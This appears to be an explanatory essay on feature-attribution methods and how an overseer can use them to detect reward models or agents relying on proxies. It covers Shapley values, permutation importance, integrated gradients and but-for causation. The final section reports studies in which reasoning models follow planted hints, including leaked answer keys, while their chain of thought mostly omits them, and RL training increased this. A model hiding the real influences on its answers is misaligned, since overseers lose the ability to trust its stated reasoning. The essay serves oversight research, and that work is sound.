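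*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) used three experiments to argue that neither version is right in general.

For the first, they used health survey records of 25,535 people to train a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index. Its interventional score was zero, as it must be for a feature that is not an input to the model, but its observational score was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with features that are inputs. Including it among the features being scored also lowered the observational scores of the others, although the model had not changed.

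In the second experiment, the team trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley value, then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one after another in order of rank. The predicted risk fell far more with the interventional rankings. A rejected applicant who used observational scores to decide what to change would waste effort on features that the model doesn't use. But the interventional rankings were certain to do better because the model was linear in the log odds of default. In such a model, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly the feature's interventional score.

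In the third experiment, the observational scores did better. The team took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing those 40 and adding noise. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by observational score recovered more of the 40, because it gave credit to genes that the model had dropped in favor of close correlates. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want that, because they have no interest in the particular model. However, a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes did about as well with interventional scores and took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours.

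Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, since interventional scores are true to the model and observational scores are true to the data. They consider being true to the model best for most uses of explainable AI, where the goal is to explain the model itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, makes the same distinction and calls interventional scores the natural choice for debugging a model and finding its mechanism. An overseer who suspects that a model relies on a proxy is debugging that model, so this view favors interventional scores.

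### Indirect influence

The best argument for observational scores is that they can expose a model that uses a forbidden feature through its correlates. In redlining, lenders refused loans by neighborhood, which let them discriminate by race without recording anyone's race. An interventional score for race would be zero in such a system. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe an "indirect influence" debate between those who hold that a feature has influence if the model's other inputs carry its information and those who find it paradoxical to credit a feature that can change without affecting the output.

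In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the input for sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but its interventional score for sex was zero. The observational scores of the two networks were similar. In principle, if the other features determine a person's sex, a developer can replace the input for sex with a formula that uses those features, and the new model will treat everyone in the data as before.

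For someone investigating discrimination, this is a serious objection to interventional scores. If a model gives men and women different predictions in the population it serves, that difference may be the harm, and it hardly matters which input produces it. An overseer worried about goal misgeneralization does need to know which input the model uses, because a proxy does its damage when it no longer matches the intended cue. If someone changed only the entry for sex in the census data, the original network's predictions could change, but the altered network's would not. The altered network's interventional score of zero correctly reflects that difference.

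Frye and colleagues also consider it a strength that observational scores are the same for any two models that give the same outputs on the data distribution. For an overseer this is a weakness, because on ordinary CoinRun levels the scores can hide the difference between an agent that seeks the coin and one that only runs right.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. These average gains agreed with the first model's observational scores, so observational scores measure predictive value when the model is good.

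Observational scores would also raise false alarms. In the example, P gets 0.225 even though the model doesn't use it. The false credit grows if the feature list contains the proxy more than once, as Kumar and colleagues show in general for redundant features. Suppose P is length in words, and the overseer adds length in characters, which is 1 exactly when P is 1. The model still outputs C. With three features, C joins first in a third of the orders and adds 0.5. In the other two thirds, at least one measure of length is already present, and C adds only 0.05. C's score falls from 0.275 to 0.2, and each measure of length gets 0.15, so together they outscore the only feature the model uses, 0.3 to 0.2. The interventional scores are still 0.5 for C and 0 for each measure of length.

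An overseer does face the redlining problem if a reward model ignores the number of words but counts paragraphs. The interventional score for words is then zero, even though longer answers usually get more reward. A high observational score for words would at least show that something associated with length goes along with the reward, but it would not identify what, because a model that responds only to correctness would produce a high score too. A better check is to treat words, paragraphs and other measures of length as one feature and change them together while keeping the content the same. Chen and colleagues also mention bias detection as a use for observational scores, but they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can find features that stand in for others.

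### Causal Shapley values

A third version is meant to capture indirect influence without treating every correlation as a cause. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) drops the distinction between a model's inputs and the real features behind them. It defines v(S) as the model's expected output if someone set the features in S in the real world, which would also change everything those features influence. A feature's score then splits into a direct effect, through its own input, and an indirect effect, through other features.

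Their example is a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature and ignores the season. For two days at 13 degrees Celsius, one in fall and one in winter, the interventional scores are identical. Causal scores give the season some credit because it influences the temperature, so they reflect that 13 degrees is warm for winter. If the season and temperature were correlated only through a common cause, the season would get no credit. Causal scores require the analyst to supply at least part of the causal structure.

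Suppose that in the running example correctness causes length, perhaps because right answers take more explaining. At C = P = 1, the causal scores for the model that outputs C are 0.5 for C and 0 for P, the same as the interventional ones. For the model that outputs P, they are 0.225 for C and 0.275 for P. The intended cue gets nearly half the credit even though this model doesn't read it, because setting C would usually determine P too. That credit is accurate while the link holds, but it misleads an overseer who wants to know what happens when the link breaks.

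Some newer causal variants describe the data rather than a model. *cc-Shapley* (2026) intervenes on the other features instead of conditioning on them, because conditioning can create associations that have no causal basis. It scores features by their relation to the target itself rather than to a model's output.

### Why a zero score does not prove that a feature is unused

If a model never uses a feature, the feature's interventional Shapley value is zero. A feature that the model does use can also have a value of zero, because a Shapley value is an average of positive and negative contributions, which can cancel.

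*Shapley Residuals* gives a simple example. An admissions rule computes f = g + d − 2dg, where g is 1 for women and −1 for men, and d is 1 for department 1 and −1 for department 2. It admits anyone with f above zero. Suppose g and d are independent and average zero, which also makes the observational and interventional scores equal. A woman who applies to department 1 gets f = 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets f = 2 and is admitted. Yet the score for gender on the woman's application is zero, because it averages two changes that cancel. Adding her gender before the department raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and adding it after the department lowers the expected output from 1 to 0.

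The man's score for gender is also zero. If the two genders and the two departments are equally common, the scores for gender in the other department are 2 for women and −2 for men. Averaging the raw scores over all four kinds of applicant gives zero again, but averaging their absolute values gives 1. Auditors should therefore use absolute values and collect them over many inputs.

Huang and Marques-Silva show that the opposite error can also occur. Their function returns x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0, with all eight inputs equally likely. At the input (1, 0, 1), x₁ is 1, so x₃ does not affect the result. Its Shapley value is still 1/8, because the average includes cases with x₁ = 0, where x₃ matters. At (1, 1, 1), the Shapley value of x₁ is zero, although x₁ determines which of the other inputs the function returns. Its contributions of +1/4 when only x₂ is already present and −1/4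 when only x₃ is present cancel out, and its other contributions are zero.

*Integrated gradients*, a method common for neural networks, has the same weakness. The analyst picks a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x. The score of a feature adds up the slope of the output with respect to that feature along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

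The integrated gradients scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Like the Shapley value, the method guarantees a score of zero for an unused feature, but a feature the model does use can also score zero if positive and negative slopes cancel, as Raskutti and colleagues note. Suppose a reward model's output is 4ℓ(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The model responds only to length and favors medium-length answers. From ℓ = 0 to ℓ = 1, the output rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so integrated gradients gives length a score of zero.

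It is unclear how often cancellation happens in practice. Raskutti and colleagues, discussing the causal version of Shapley values, say they know of no evidence that it is frequent. But cancellation is a special case of a broader problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about methods whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and which score each feature from its own function when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet these conditions. For any model behaviour near an input and any score, there is a model that has both. This is possible because the scores also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input, near the baseline, where a flexible model can do anything. In the worst case, a test that relies on such scores is no better than guessing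 when used to tell whether small changes in a feature affect the output.

A worst case could be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see which ones the output was sensitive to, then checked whether large scores identified those features. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the slope near the input sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

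These results concern small changes around one input. Interventional scores can still be informative, and in the example with C and P they identify the right feature. But the results make it risky to clear a model because of a low score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs and observing its output instead. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, in a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs. If a 5% change in those features moves the output by more than 1%, the test detects this more than 90% of the time, and it raises no false alarms. For a single proxy with two possible values, one extra run per input is enough.

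## Input combinations that never occur in the data

When two features nearly always vary together, changing one and keeping the other creates a combination that never appeared in training. Training did not constrain the model's output on such inputs, so the output may be arbitrary. This is the main objection to independent resampling and interventional Shapley values, which both depend on such combinations. Borgonovo and colleagues note that shuffling a data table can produce retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

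The linear model with two nearly cancelling terms, from the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, is a simple case. *Conditional Feature Importance (CFI)*, lecture slides from the machine learning group SLDS-LMU at the University of Munich, has a version in which the target is x₃ plus a little noise and the fitted model is roughly 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂ + x₃. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is relevant to the target, and they are near-copies of each other with a variance of about 1. When either one is shuffled, the two terms no longer cancel, which adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42, so both features score as important.

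A linear model follows the same formula everywhere, but more flexible models can behave one way near their training data and quite differently far from it.

### Forests and neural networks away from their data

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou make the fullest case for the objection in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (first released by Hooker and Mentch in 2019 as *Please Stop Permuting Features*). They designed the ten-feature simulation that Borgonovo and colleagues later reused, in which x₁ to x₅ all have a coefficient of 1 and only x₁ and x₂ can be correlated. They trained a forest, a neural network and a linear model, and ranked the features by independent permutation. When x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated, the rankings for all three models matched the order of the true coefficients. At a correlation of 0.9, x₁ and x₂ ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅ for the forest and the network, and often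 above x₉, which has a coefficient of 1.2. The linear model's ranking stayed the same.

The team lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, then varied the correlation between them from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, any correlation between x₁ and x₂ made them look more important than features with a coefficient of 1. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

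A smaller experiment shows where the error comes from. The target is x₁ plus slight noise, and x₂ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The team trained forests on 200 such points. Each tree in a forest divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average target of the training points in a box. The training points all lie near the diagonal, where x₁ and x₂ are both low or both high, so splitting on x₂ works nearly as well as splitting on x₁, and the trees split on both. An input with a low x₁ and a high x₂ lies in a corner with no data. The box that covers this corner must extend to the diagonal to include any training points. In some trees it includes points where both features are low, and in others points where both are high. The forest averages these predictions, so its output in the corner depends on x₂ even though the target does not.

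Neural networks made a different kind of error. The team trained 100 of them on data of this kind, and their outputs varied much more from one network to the next in the corners without data than near the data.

An overseer should treat these two errors differently. The forest has learned to use a correlate of the right feature, and raising x₂ tends to push its output in one direction. A network whose output fluctuates in the empty corners shows no consistent direction, and retraining it would produce different fluctuations. A permutation score can be high in both cases because it measures only how much the error grows. Checking whether the output moves the same way each time x₂ rises would help distinguish the two errors.

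The most extreme scores come from models with unbounded output. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression with interaction terms on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 entries, with a mean house value of 22.5 and a variance of about 84. Independent permutation gave the share of land zoned for large lots a score of about 220, and their version of conditional permutation reduced this to 0.72. For one house with a value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, SHAP attributed 448 to the property tax rate. One of the predictions used to calculate that figure was −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data had much steadier scores, as expected, because a forest averages training targets and can't predict outside their range.

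The regression does return −1,000 for that input, so the scores describe the model accurately. But a few absurd inputs outweigh all the ordinary ones in the average, so an overseer learns little from the average about how the model values actual houses.

### What the statistical remedies measure

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou consider four replacements for ordinary permutation:

- Draw the feature conditionally on the others and keep the model.
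- Drop the feature and train a new model.
- Shuffle the feature and train a new model.
- Draw the feature conditionally and train a new model.

In their simulation, all four methods ranked the features in the same order, apart from sampling noise, and gave x₁ and x₂ less importance as their correlation rose. The team regards the last method as close to a gold standard, because shuffling and retraining can still produce false discoveries. They showed this by adding noise features that each had a correlation of 0.7 with one of the original ten but carried no further information about the target. A significance test should flag such features about 5% of the time. The rate was close to 5% when the test used conditional draws for comparison, but often far higher when it used shuffled features, especially when there were many noise features.

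The choice also matters on real data. Among 14 features used to predict hourly bike rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when it was shuffled and the model retrained, presumably because the new model could use related features instead.

These remedies can require a lot of computation. *TRIP* (2025), which presents a test for biased permutation scores, reports that an established conditional scheme works well on up to about 500 data points but is computationally intractable on larger sets. Retraining requires a new model for every feature.

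For an overseer, these remedies have a bigger problem than the computation they require. Three of them examine a newly trained model instead of the one in use. The fourth keeps the model, but its error-based score for a proxy is zero whether or not the model uses the proxy. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou say they are interested in statistical inference, as opposed to a "model audit", which takes a trained model as fixed and summarizes its behaviour. They add that the right summary of a fixed function depends on the application. Their argument against permutation is therefore mostly about learning from data, and an auditor can accept it and still use permutation.

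### Two features that never differ

Perfect correlation is the hardest case. In the example of two identical features from Raskutti and colleagues, the target is their average. A model that outputs ½x₁ + ½x₂ is always right, but so is a model that outputs x₂ alone. In fact every model of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

is always right, whatever the number w. When x₁ and x₂ are equal, w drops out and the output is their common value. A data set of any size therefore contains no information about w, and Raskutti and colleagues call the function non-identifiable.

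Conditional permutation gives both features a score of zero for every w. Independent permutation, with squared error and features of variance 1, gives 2w² to x₁ and 2(1 − w)² to x₂. For w = ½ both scores are 0.5. For w = 0 they are 0 and 2, and for w = 5 they are 50 and 32. The models are different functions, although a statistician can fairly object that the differences in score have nothing to do with the data, since all the models agree on every data point. Anyone who can run a model can find its w in a single run, because its output at the input (2, 0) is 2w.

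Neither running the model nor examining the data shows what the model should output at (2, 0). Only the designers can say, as with the coin in CoinRun.

Raskutti and colleagues also prove a lemma that states when the data can show whether a function depends on a feature. Under four conditions, Xⱼ is conditionally irrelevant to the target exactly when the function f does not depend on it:

1. The target equals f(X) exactly, with no noise.
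2. With the other features fixed, f changes continuously as Xⱼ changes, without jumps. (The exact requirement, absolute continuity, is slightly stronger.)
3. With the other features fixed, Xⱼ has a probability density that is positive almost everywhere on the range of values it can take.
4. The other features do not determine Xⱼ.

If f doesn't depend on Xⱼ, the other features already determine the target, so Xⱼ adds no information about it. Conversely, if Xⱼ adds no information once the other features are known, f must be constant over the values that Xⱼ can take alongside them, because otherwise knowing Xⱼ would help predict the target.

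An overseer can't use the lemma directly. The target is the correct answer, and a model that has learned a proxy computes something else, so the first condition fails. It holds automatically if the overseer puts the model's own output in place of the target (and the model always gives the same output for the same input). The fourth condition then becomes the critical one. It holds for the proxy P in the running example, because P still varies when the cue C is known, and it fails if C and P always agree. That is why changes in output under conditional resampling reveal reliance on P in the first case but not in the second. (C and P have only two values each, so the conditions about continuity and density don't literally apply, but the same reasoning works in the running example because all four combinations occur.)

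Even when all four conditions hold, the conclusion covers only the support, the set of input combinations that can occur under the data distribution. Suppose the answers in a data set have at most 1,000 words, and a reward model's score doesn't depend on length up to 1,000 words but rises with every word after that. Length is irrelevant to this model by the lemma's standard.

### Impossible, unseen and rare inputs

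Goal misgeneralization appears when a correlation that held in training breaks, so an overseer has to know what the model does in that case. The CoinRun levels that revealed the problem were outside the training data, so a rule against such inputs would have prevented the experiment. The agent also kept its skills on those levels, so its behaviour there was far from arbitrary.

This reply justifies only strange inputs that the model could receive. Suppose an overseer describes each answer by its number of words and its number of characters, and shuffling pairs 400 words with 300 characters. No text fits that description, so a reward model that reads text can never receive it, and an importance score should not count what the model would do with it. But a model that reads a table of numbers can receive a combination that is impossible in the world, because of a typing error or a broken sensor.

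A CoinRun level with the coin halfway along is possible but absent from the training data. It should still get full weight when measuring feature importance, provided the designers can say what the agent ought to do there. Its absence from training doesn't show how often it will occur later.

Long wrong answers are rare but do occur, making up 2.5% of inputs in the running example. They should count too, and an overseer can take them from the data instead of constructing them. It is harder to decide how much weight to give them. C and P disagree on 5% of real inputs but on 50% of the inputs that independent resampling creates, so for a model that outputs P, the error rate after resampling greatly overstates the error rate on present data. The present rate may also be a poor forecast of future errors. If a reward model favors length, a language model trained against it will learn to write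 long answers, including wrong ones, and the rare combination will become common.

Frequencies can't distinguish impossible combinations from possible ones that were never observed, because both have a frequency of zero in the data. Someone has to judge which combinations are possible, and they can be wrong. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou illustrate unrealistic inputs with a model that includes gender and pregnancy, where shuffling values creates pregnant men. But some transgender men become pregnant, and a hospital's model may receive their records. Excluding the combination as impossible would hide how the model handles those records.

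A model may also behave differently on inputs that are recognizably artificial, so natural examples are preferable where they exist.

### Resampling within groups and reporting both scores

One compromise is to shuffle a feature only among similar cases. *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features* (Molnar, König et al., 2020) trains a decision tree to predict the feature from all the others. The tree splits the data into groups within which the feature depends less on the others, and the analyst shuffles it separately in each group. In the paper's example, x₁ is centered on 0 when x₂ is below 0.5, and on 4 with a wider spread otherwise. Shuffling x₁ across all the data gives many cases with a low x₂ an unrealistically high x₁, and shuffling within the two groups avoids this. When the relation between features is a smooth line instead of a step, grouping reduces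 the number of unrealistic inputs but doesn't eliminate them. An earlier method, from *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, takes its groups from the trees of the forest under study.

With a single group, the method is the same as independent resampling, and with many small groups it approaches conditional resampling. For an overseer, preserving only the relations that make a combination possible would be more useful than choosing the grouping that best preserves the data distribution. If the tree splits on C, shuffling P within each group is the same as conditional resampling, and the error-based score of P falls to zero again. An overseer could instead shuffle the word count and character count as a pair across both right and wrong answers. The two counts would remain consistent with each other but would no longer correlate with correctness.

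Another compromise is to take small steps. Borgonovo and colleagues divide a feature's range into narrow intervals, move each data point to the two ends of its interval, and average the squared ratio of the change in output to the step size. At a correlation of 0.9 in the ten-feature simulation, this measure gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, which matches their equal coefficients. So we can sometimes measure reliance without going far from the data. But the results depend on the interval width, and small steps can miss a threshold. If the output jumps at a value far from every data point, it will look flat near all of them, as Hooker, Mentch and Zhou point out for methods that use slopes.

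Reporting both the independent and the conditional score takes little extra work and prevents some misreadings. Molnar and colleagues consider the model x₁ − 0.1x₂ + x₃, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.978. Features x₁ and x₃ have the same weight and the same independent score, but the conditional score of x₁ is much lower. If the model predicts perfectly, the independent score of x₁ under squared error is 2 and its conditional score is about 0.09. Someone who saw only the conditional score could conclude that the model hardly uses x₁.

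When a model relies on a proxy, the proxy has a high independent score and a conditional score of zero. The irrelevant pair in 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂ + x₃ shows the same pattern. Shuffling the two correlated features together gives a third score that distinguishes the two cases. The table uses the error rate for the first two models and squared error for the third.

| Model | Feature | Independent score | Conditional score | Score when shuffled with its correlate |
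|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs C | P | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Outputs P | P | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂ + x₃ | x₁ | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the model relies on information carried by C and P together, and the independent score shows that it gets this from P. In the third row, the pair contributes nothing as long as x₁ and x₂ are equal. The 0.18 matters only if they can differ in use, because a gap of 1 between them would shift the prediction by 0.3.

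## What a single decision depends on

An average over many inputs can hide how a model uses a proxy. In the example with the intended cue C and the proxy P, setting P to 1 instead of 0 raises the average output by 0.5 for three of the five models. One outputs the average of C and P, one outputs "C or P", and one outputs "C and P". They look alike only because this average mixes inputs that already have P with inputs that lack it. The table separates these two groups.

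| Change | Average of C and P | C or P | C and P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set P to 1 instead of 0, on all inputs | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Remove P where it is 1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.95 |
| Add P where it is 0 | +0.5 | +0.95 | +0.05 |

When P is 1, C is usually 1 as well, and that is enough for "C or P" to output 1. Removing P makes a difference only on the 5% of these inputs where C is 0. For "C and P" it makes a difference on the other 95%. Adding P reverses the pattern. Nothing cancels here, as positive and negative contributions can in a Shapley value, since adding P never lowers any of these outputs. (Statisticians call the last two rows the effects on the treated and on the untreated, and both can also be estimated for real texts.)

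### The but-for test

To explain a single decision, an overseer can ask whether it would have been different without a given feature. Lawyers call this the but-for test. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a version in which a feature's value is a but-for cause of an output if both actually occurred and some other value of the feature would have led to a different output.

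Suppose again that C means "the answer is correct" and P means "the answer is long". The "C or P" model gives a long wrong answer a 1. It would have given a short wrong answer a 0, so length is a but-for cause of the 1. The "C and P" model gives a long correct answer a 1, and both features are but-for causes because the output would have been 0 without either one.

When an edit to the input changes a language model's answer, the change may be noise. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the changed answers are no evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every targeted edit with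 a harmless paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they reanalyzed an earlier study of clinical models this way, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method did detect a small but consistent gender bias in models that predict people's occupations from their biographies. It works better on the probabilities of the answers than on the answers themselves, because an answer's probability can fall from 95% to 85% without changing which answer the model gives.

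### Necessity and sufficiency

The but-for test gives a verdict on one input. Two probabilities summarize such verdicts over many inputs:

necessity of P = Pr(the output would be 0 if P were 0, given that P and the output are both 1)

sufficiency of P = Pr(the output would be 1 if P were 1, given that P and the output are both 0)

| | Outputs C | Outputs P | C or P | C and P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
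| Necessity of P | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Sufficiency of P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

In the "C or P" model, the proxy is always sufficient for the decision but rarely necessary, while in the "C and P" model it is always necessary but rarely sufficient.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) uses "necessity" and "sufficiency" for different quantities. A factor's sufficiency is the share of inputs with the factor that get the output, and its necessity is the share of inputs with the output that have the factor. If the analyst takes these shares from the original data, P scores 0.95 on both for the model that outputs C, even though that model ignores P. The shares measure association, so an overseer who reads that a feature is "necessary" should check whether anyone tested this by changing the feature.

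### Overdetermined decisions and actual causation

The "C or P" model outputs 1 on a long correct answer, and it would still output 1 if the answer were long but wrong, or correct but short. Neither feature is therefore a cause under the but-for test. Such a decision is overdetermined, and overdetermined decisions are common when cue and proxy are correlated. The model outputs 1 on 52.5% of inputs, and both features are present on 47.5%, so about 90% of its positive outputs are overdetermined. The "C and P" model's output of 0 on a short wrong answer is also overdetermined, because the absence of either feature is enough to produce a 0.

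Accounts of *actual causation*, the causation of one particular event, try to handle such cases. The most influential, which began with Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, describes a situation with variables and equations and applies the but-for test while holding some of the other variables at chosen values, within certain limits. One of Halpern's examples is a forest that burns down after lightning strikes a tree and an arsonist drops a lit match, when either would have been enough. Without the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and the match is a cause by the same reasoning. In the "C or P" model, length is a cause of the high score for a long correct answer, because the score would have depended on length if the answer had been wrong. In the model that outputs C, length is never a cause, because the output doesn't depend on length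 for any value of C.

Halpern's stricter 2015 revision allows the other variables to be held only at their actual values. If lightning and a match both occur and either would be enough to start a fire, they form a single cause together, and each is only part of it, because both have to change before the fire disappears. If the fire needs both, each is a full cause, so the revised definition also separates "or" from "and". It excludes features that play no role by requiring that a cause contain nothing superfluous.

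Holding variables fixed also helps when one route to an outcome blocks another. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a lending rule that rejects Alice, who has bad credit, because she is a woman, without checking her credit. If she were a man, the rule would have checked his credit and rejected him too, so her gender fails the but-for test. But no credit check actually failed, and if that fact is held fixed, changing her gender alone changes the decision, so her gender counts as the cause. This rule gives the same output for every input as one that rejects anyone who is a woman or has bad credit, and differs only in an internal step.

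These accounts are still in dispute. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them and compares twelve formal definitions. An objection that matters to an overseer is that the verdict depends on which variables the analyst puts into the model. Suppose someone adds a variable B to the forest fire model. B is 1 if a match falls and no lightning strikes, and the forest burns if lightning strikes or B is 1. The forest burns in exactly the same circumstances as before, but by Halpern's revised definition the lightning is now the only cause, and the match isn't part of any cause.

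Halpern considers this dependence on the choice of variables a strength, because the choice expresses what the analyst cares about. In an audit it is a weakness, because a developer could describe the "C or P" model as "C, or P when C is absent", and the score of a long correct answer would then never be attributed to the proxy. The opposite description, "P, or C when P is absent", would attribute the score entirely to the proxy. An auditor could insist that the variables match steps the model actually carries out, but finding these steps requires studying the network's internals. Reporting the model's output for all four combinations of C and P is simpler and doesn't depend on how anyone describes the model.

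### Features that a model should use, but not alone

Finding that a decision depends on a feature does not show that something is wrong. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that researchers call two different kinds of feature "spurious". The director's name in a film review is irrelevant to whether the review is positive. Many lists of spurious features also include the word "not", because models tend to predict that two sentences contradict each other whenever it appears. But a reader has to take "not" into account to judge whether they do.

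Joshi and colleagues separate the two kinds by necessity and sufficiency, which they define for the correct label rather than a model's output. Necessity is the probability that the correct label would change if the feature did, and sufficiency is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label. A director's name is low on both, while the word "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. For future work, they suggest training models so that a feature is as necessary and as sufficient for the output as it is for the correct label. By this standard, the "C or P" and "C and P" models are both at fault, because length doesn't affect the correct label in the running example.

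Real proxies can be less clear-cut. If an overseer cuts a proof to ten words and the reward falls, the reward model may be working properly, because a full proof won't fit into ten words. With a feature like length, the overseer has to keep the feature and change the rest, to see whether the feature alone is enough to produce the output.

That test has its own difficulty, because changing the rest brings in new features. Joshi and colleagues show this with word overlap. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, and models are inclined to answer yes when the two share most of their words. They trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, on a standard data set called MNLI and tested it on two collections of high-overlap pairs:

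| Test pairs with high word overlap | Correct when the second sentence follows | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, a set built to expose this habit | 99.9% | 56.2% |
| Pairs from MNLI itself | 97.1% | 93.6% |

The first row suggests that overlap is often enough to produce a yes, while the second suggests it seldom is. The HANS pairs also require grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so part of the drop may come from a lack of skill. The CoinRun experiments also had to distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal.

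### Explaining a past decision and predicting future ones

Halpern notes that philosophers distinguish claims about particular events from general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer". An overseer needs claims about particular events to explain a past decision, and general claims to predict future ones.

When a reward model gives a bad answer a high score, the overseer should apply the but-for test to that answer, one feature at a time. If no single change lowers the score, the decision may be overdetermined, and the next step is to change features in pairs or groups. Averages are of little use for this. In the "C or P" model, length has an average necessity of only 0.05, but it is the only reason a long wrong answer gets a high score.

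To predict future decisions, the overseer needs to know what the model outputs for each combination of features, and how common each combination will become. P has the same average effect in the "C or P" and "C and P" models, and the two models are equally accurate. Suppose a language model trained against one of them learns to make every answer long, while half its answers are still wrong. "C or P" gives every answer a 1, so it is wrong half the time. "C and P" makes no mistakes, because its output now equals C. If every answer becomes short instead, "C or P" makes no mistakes and "C and P" rejects every correct answer.

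Optimization against a reward model tends to add whatever raises the score, so for reward hacking it is usually more urgent to measure whether a proxy is sufficient to raise the score than whether it is necessary. Necessity matters more if the proxy may disappear in use while the intended cue remains, because a model that needs the proxy will then stop responding to the cue. For goal misgeneralization, the overseer often can't know in advance whether the proxy will appear without the cue or the cue without the proxy, and so has to measure both sufficiency and necessity.

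### Hints and stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If this text included everything that influenced the answer, an overseer could find those influences by reading it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested whether it does by applying the but-for test and then checking the reasoning. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors it or what looks like the grader's code with the answer in it. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint very probably made the difference, and a second model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

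Part of that paper concerns reward hacking directly. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when reinforcement learning made a model use the hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Training had made the model rely more on a proxy, and this was much easier to detect from its answers than from its explanations.

Young repeated the basic test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, a text hint changed the answer to the hinted one. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 35.5% for an answer the model had supposedly given in an earlier conversation and 79.4% for an answer key obtained without authorization. A rough keyword count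 found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint.

The absolute rates are uncertain. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the original figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a more lenient judge may explain the gap. Classifying the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

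Anthropic's published reports on some later models stated that the test had stopped working because those models hardly used the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post on work that an automated research system at Redwood Research carried out, disagrees. It covers thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed some wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed a small square printed beside a wrong option on 24% of the questions that counted. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most, and they rarely acknowledged them. (For these models the judge saw only a summary of the reasoning, so the summary may have dropped some acknowledgments.)

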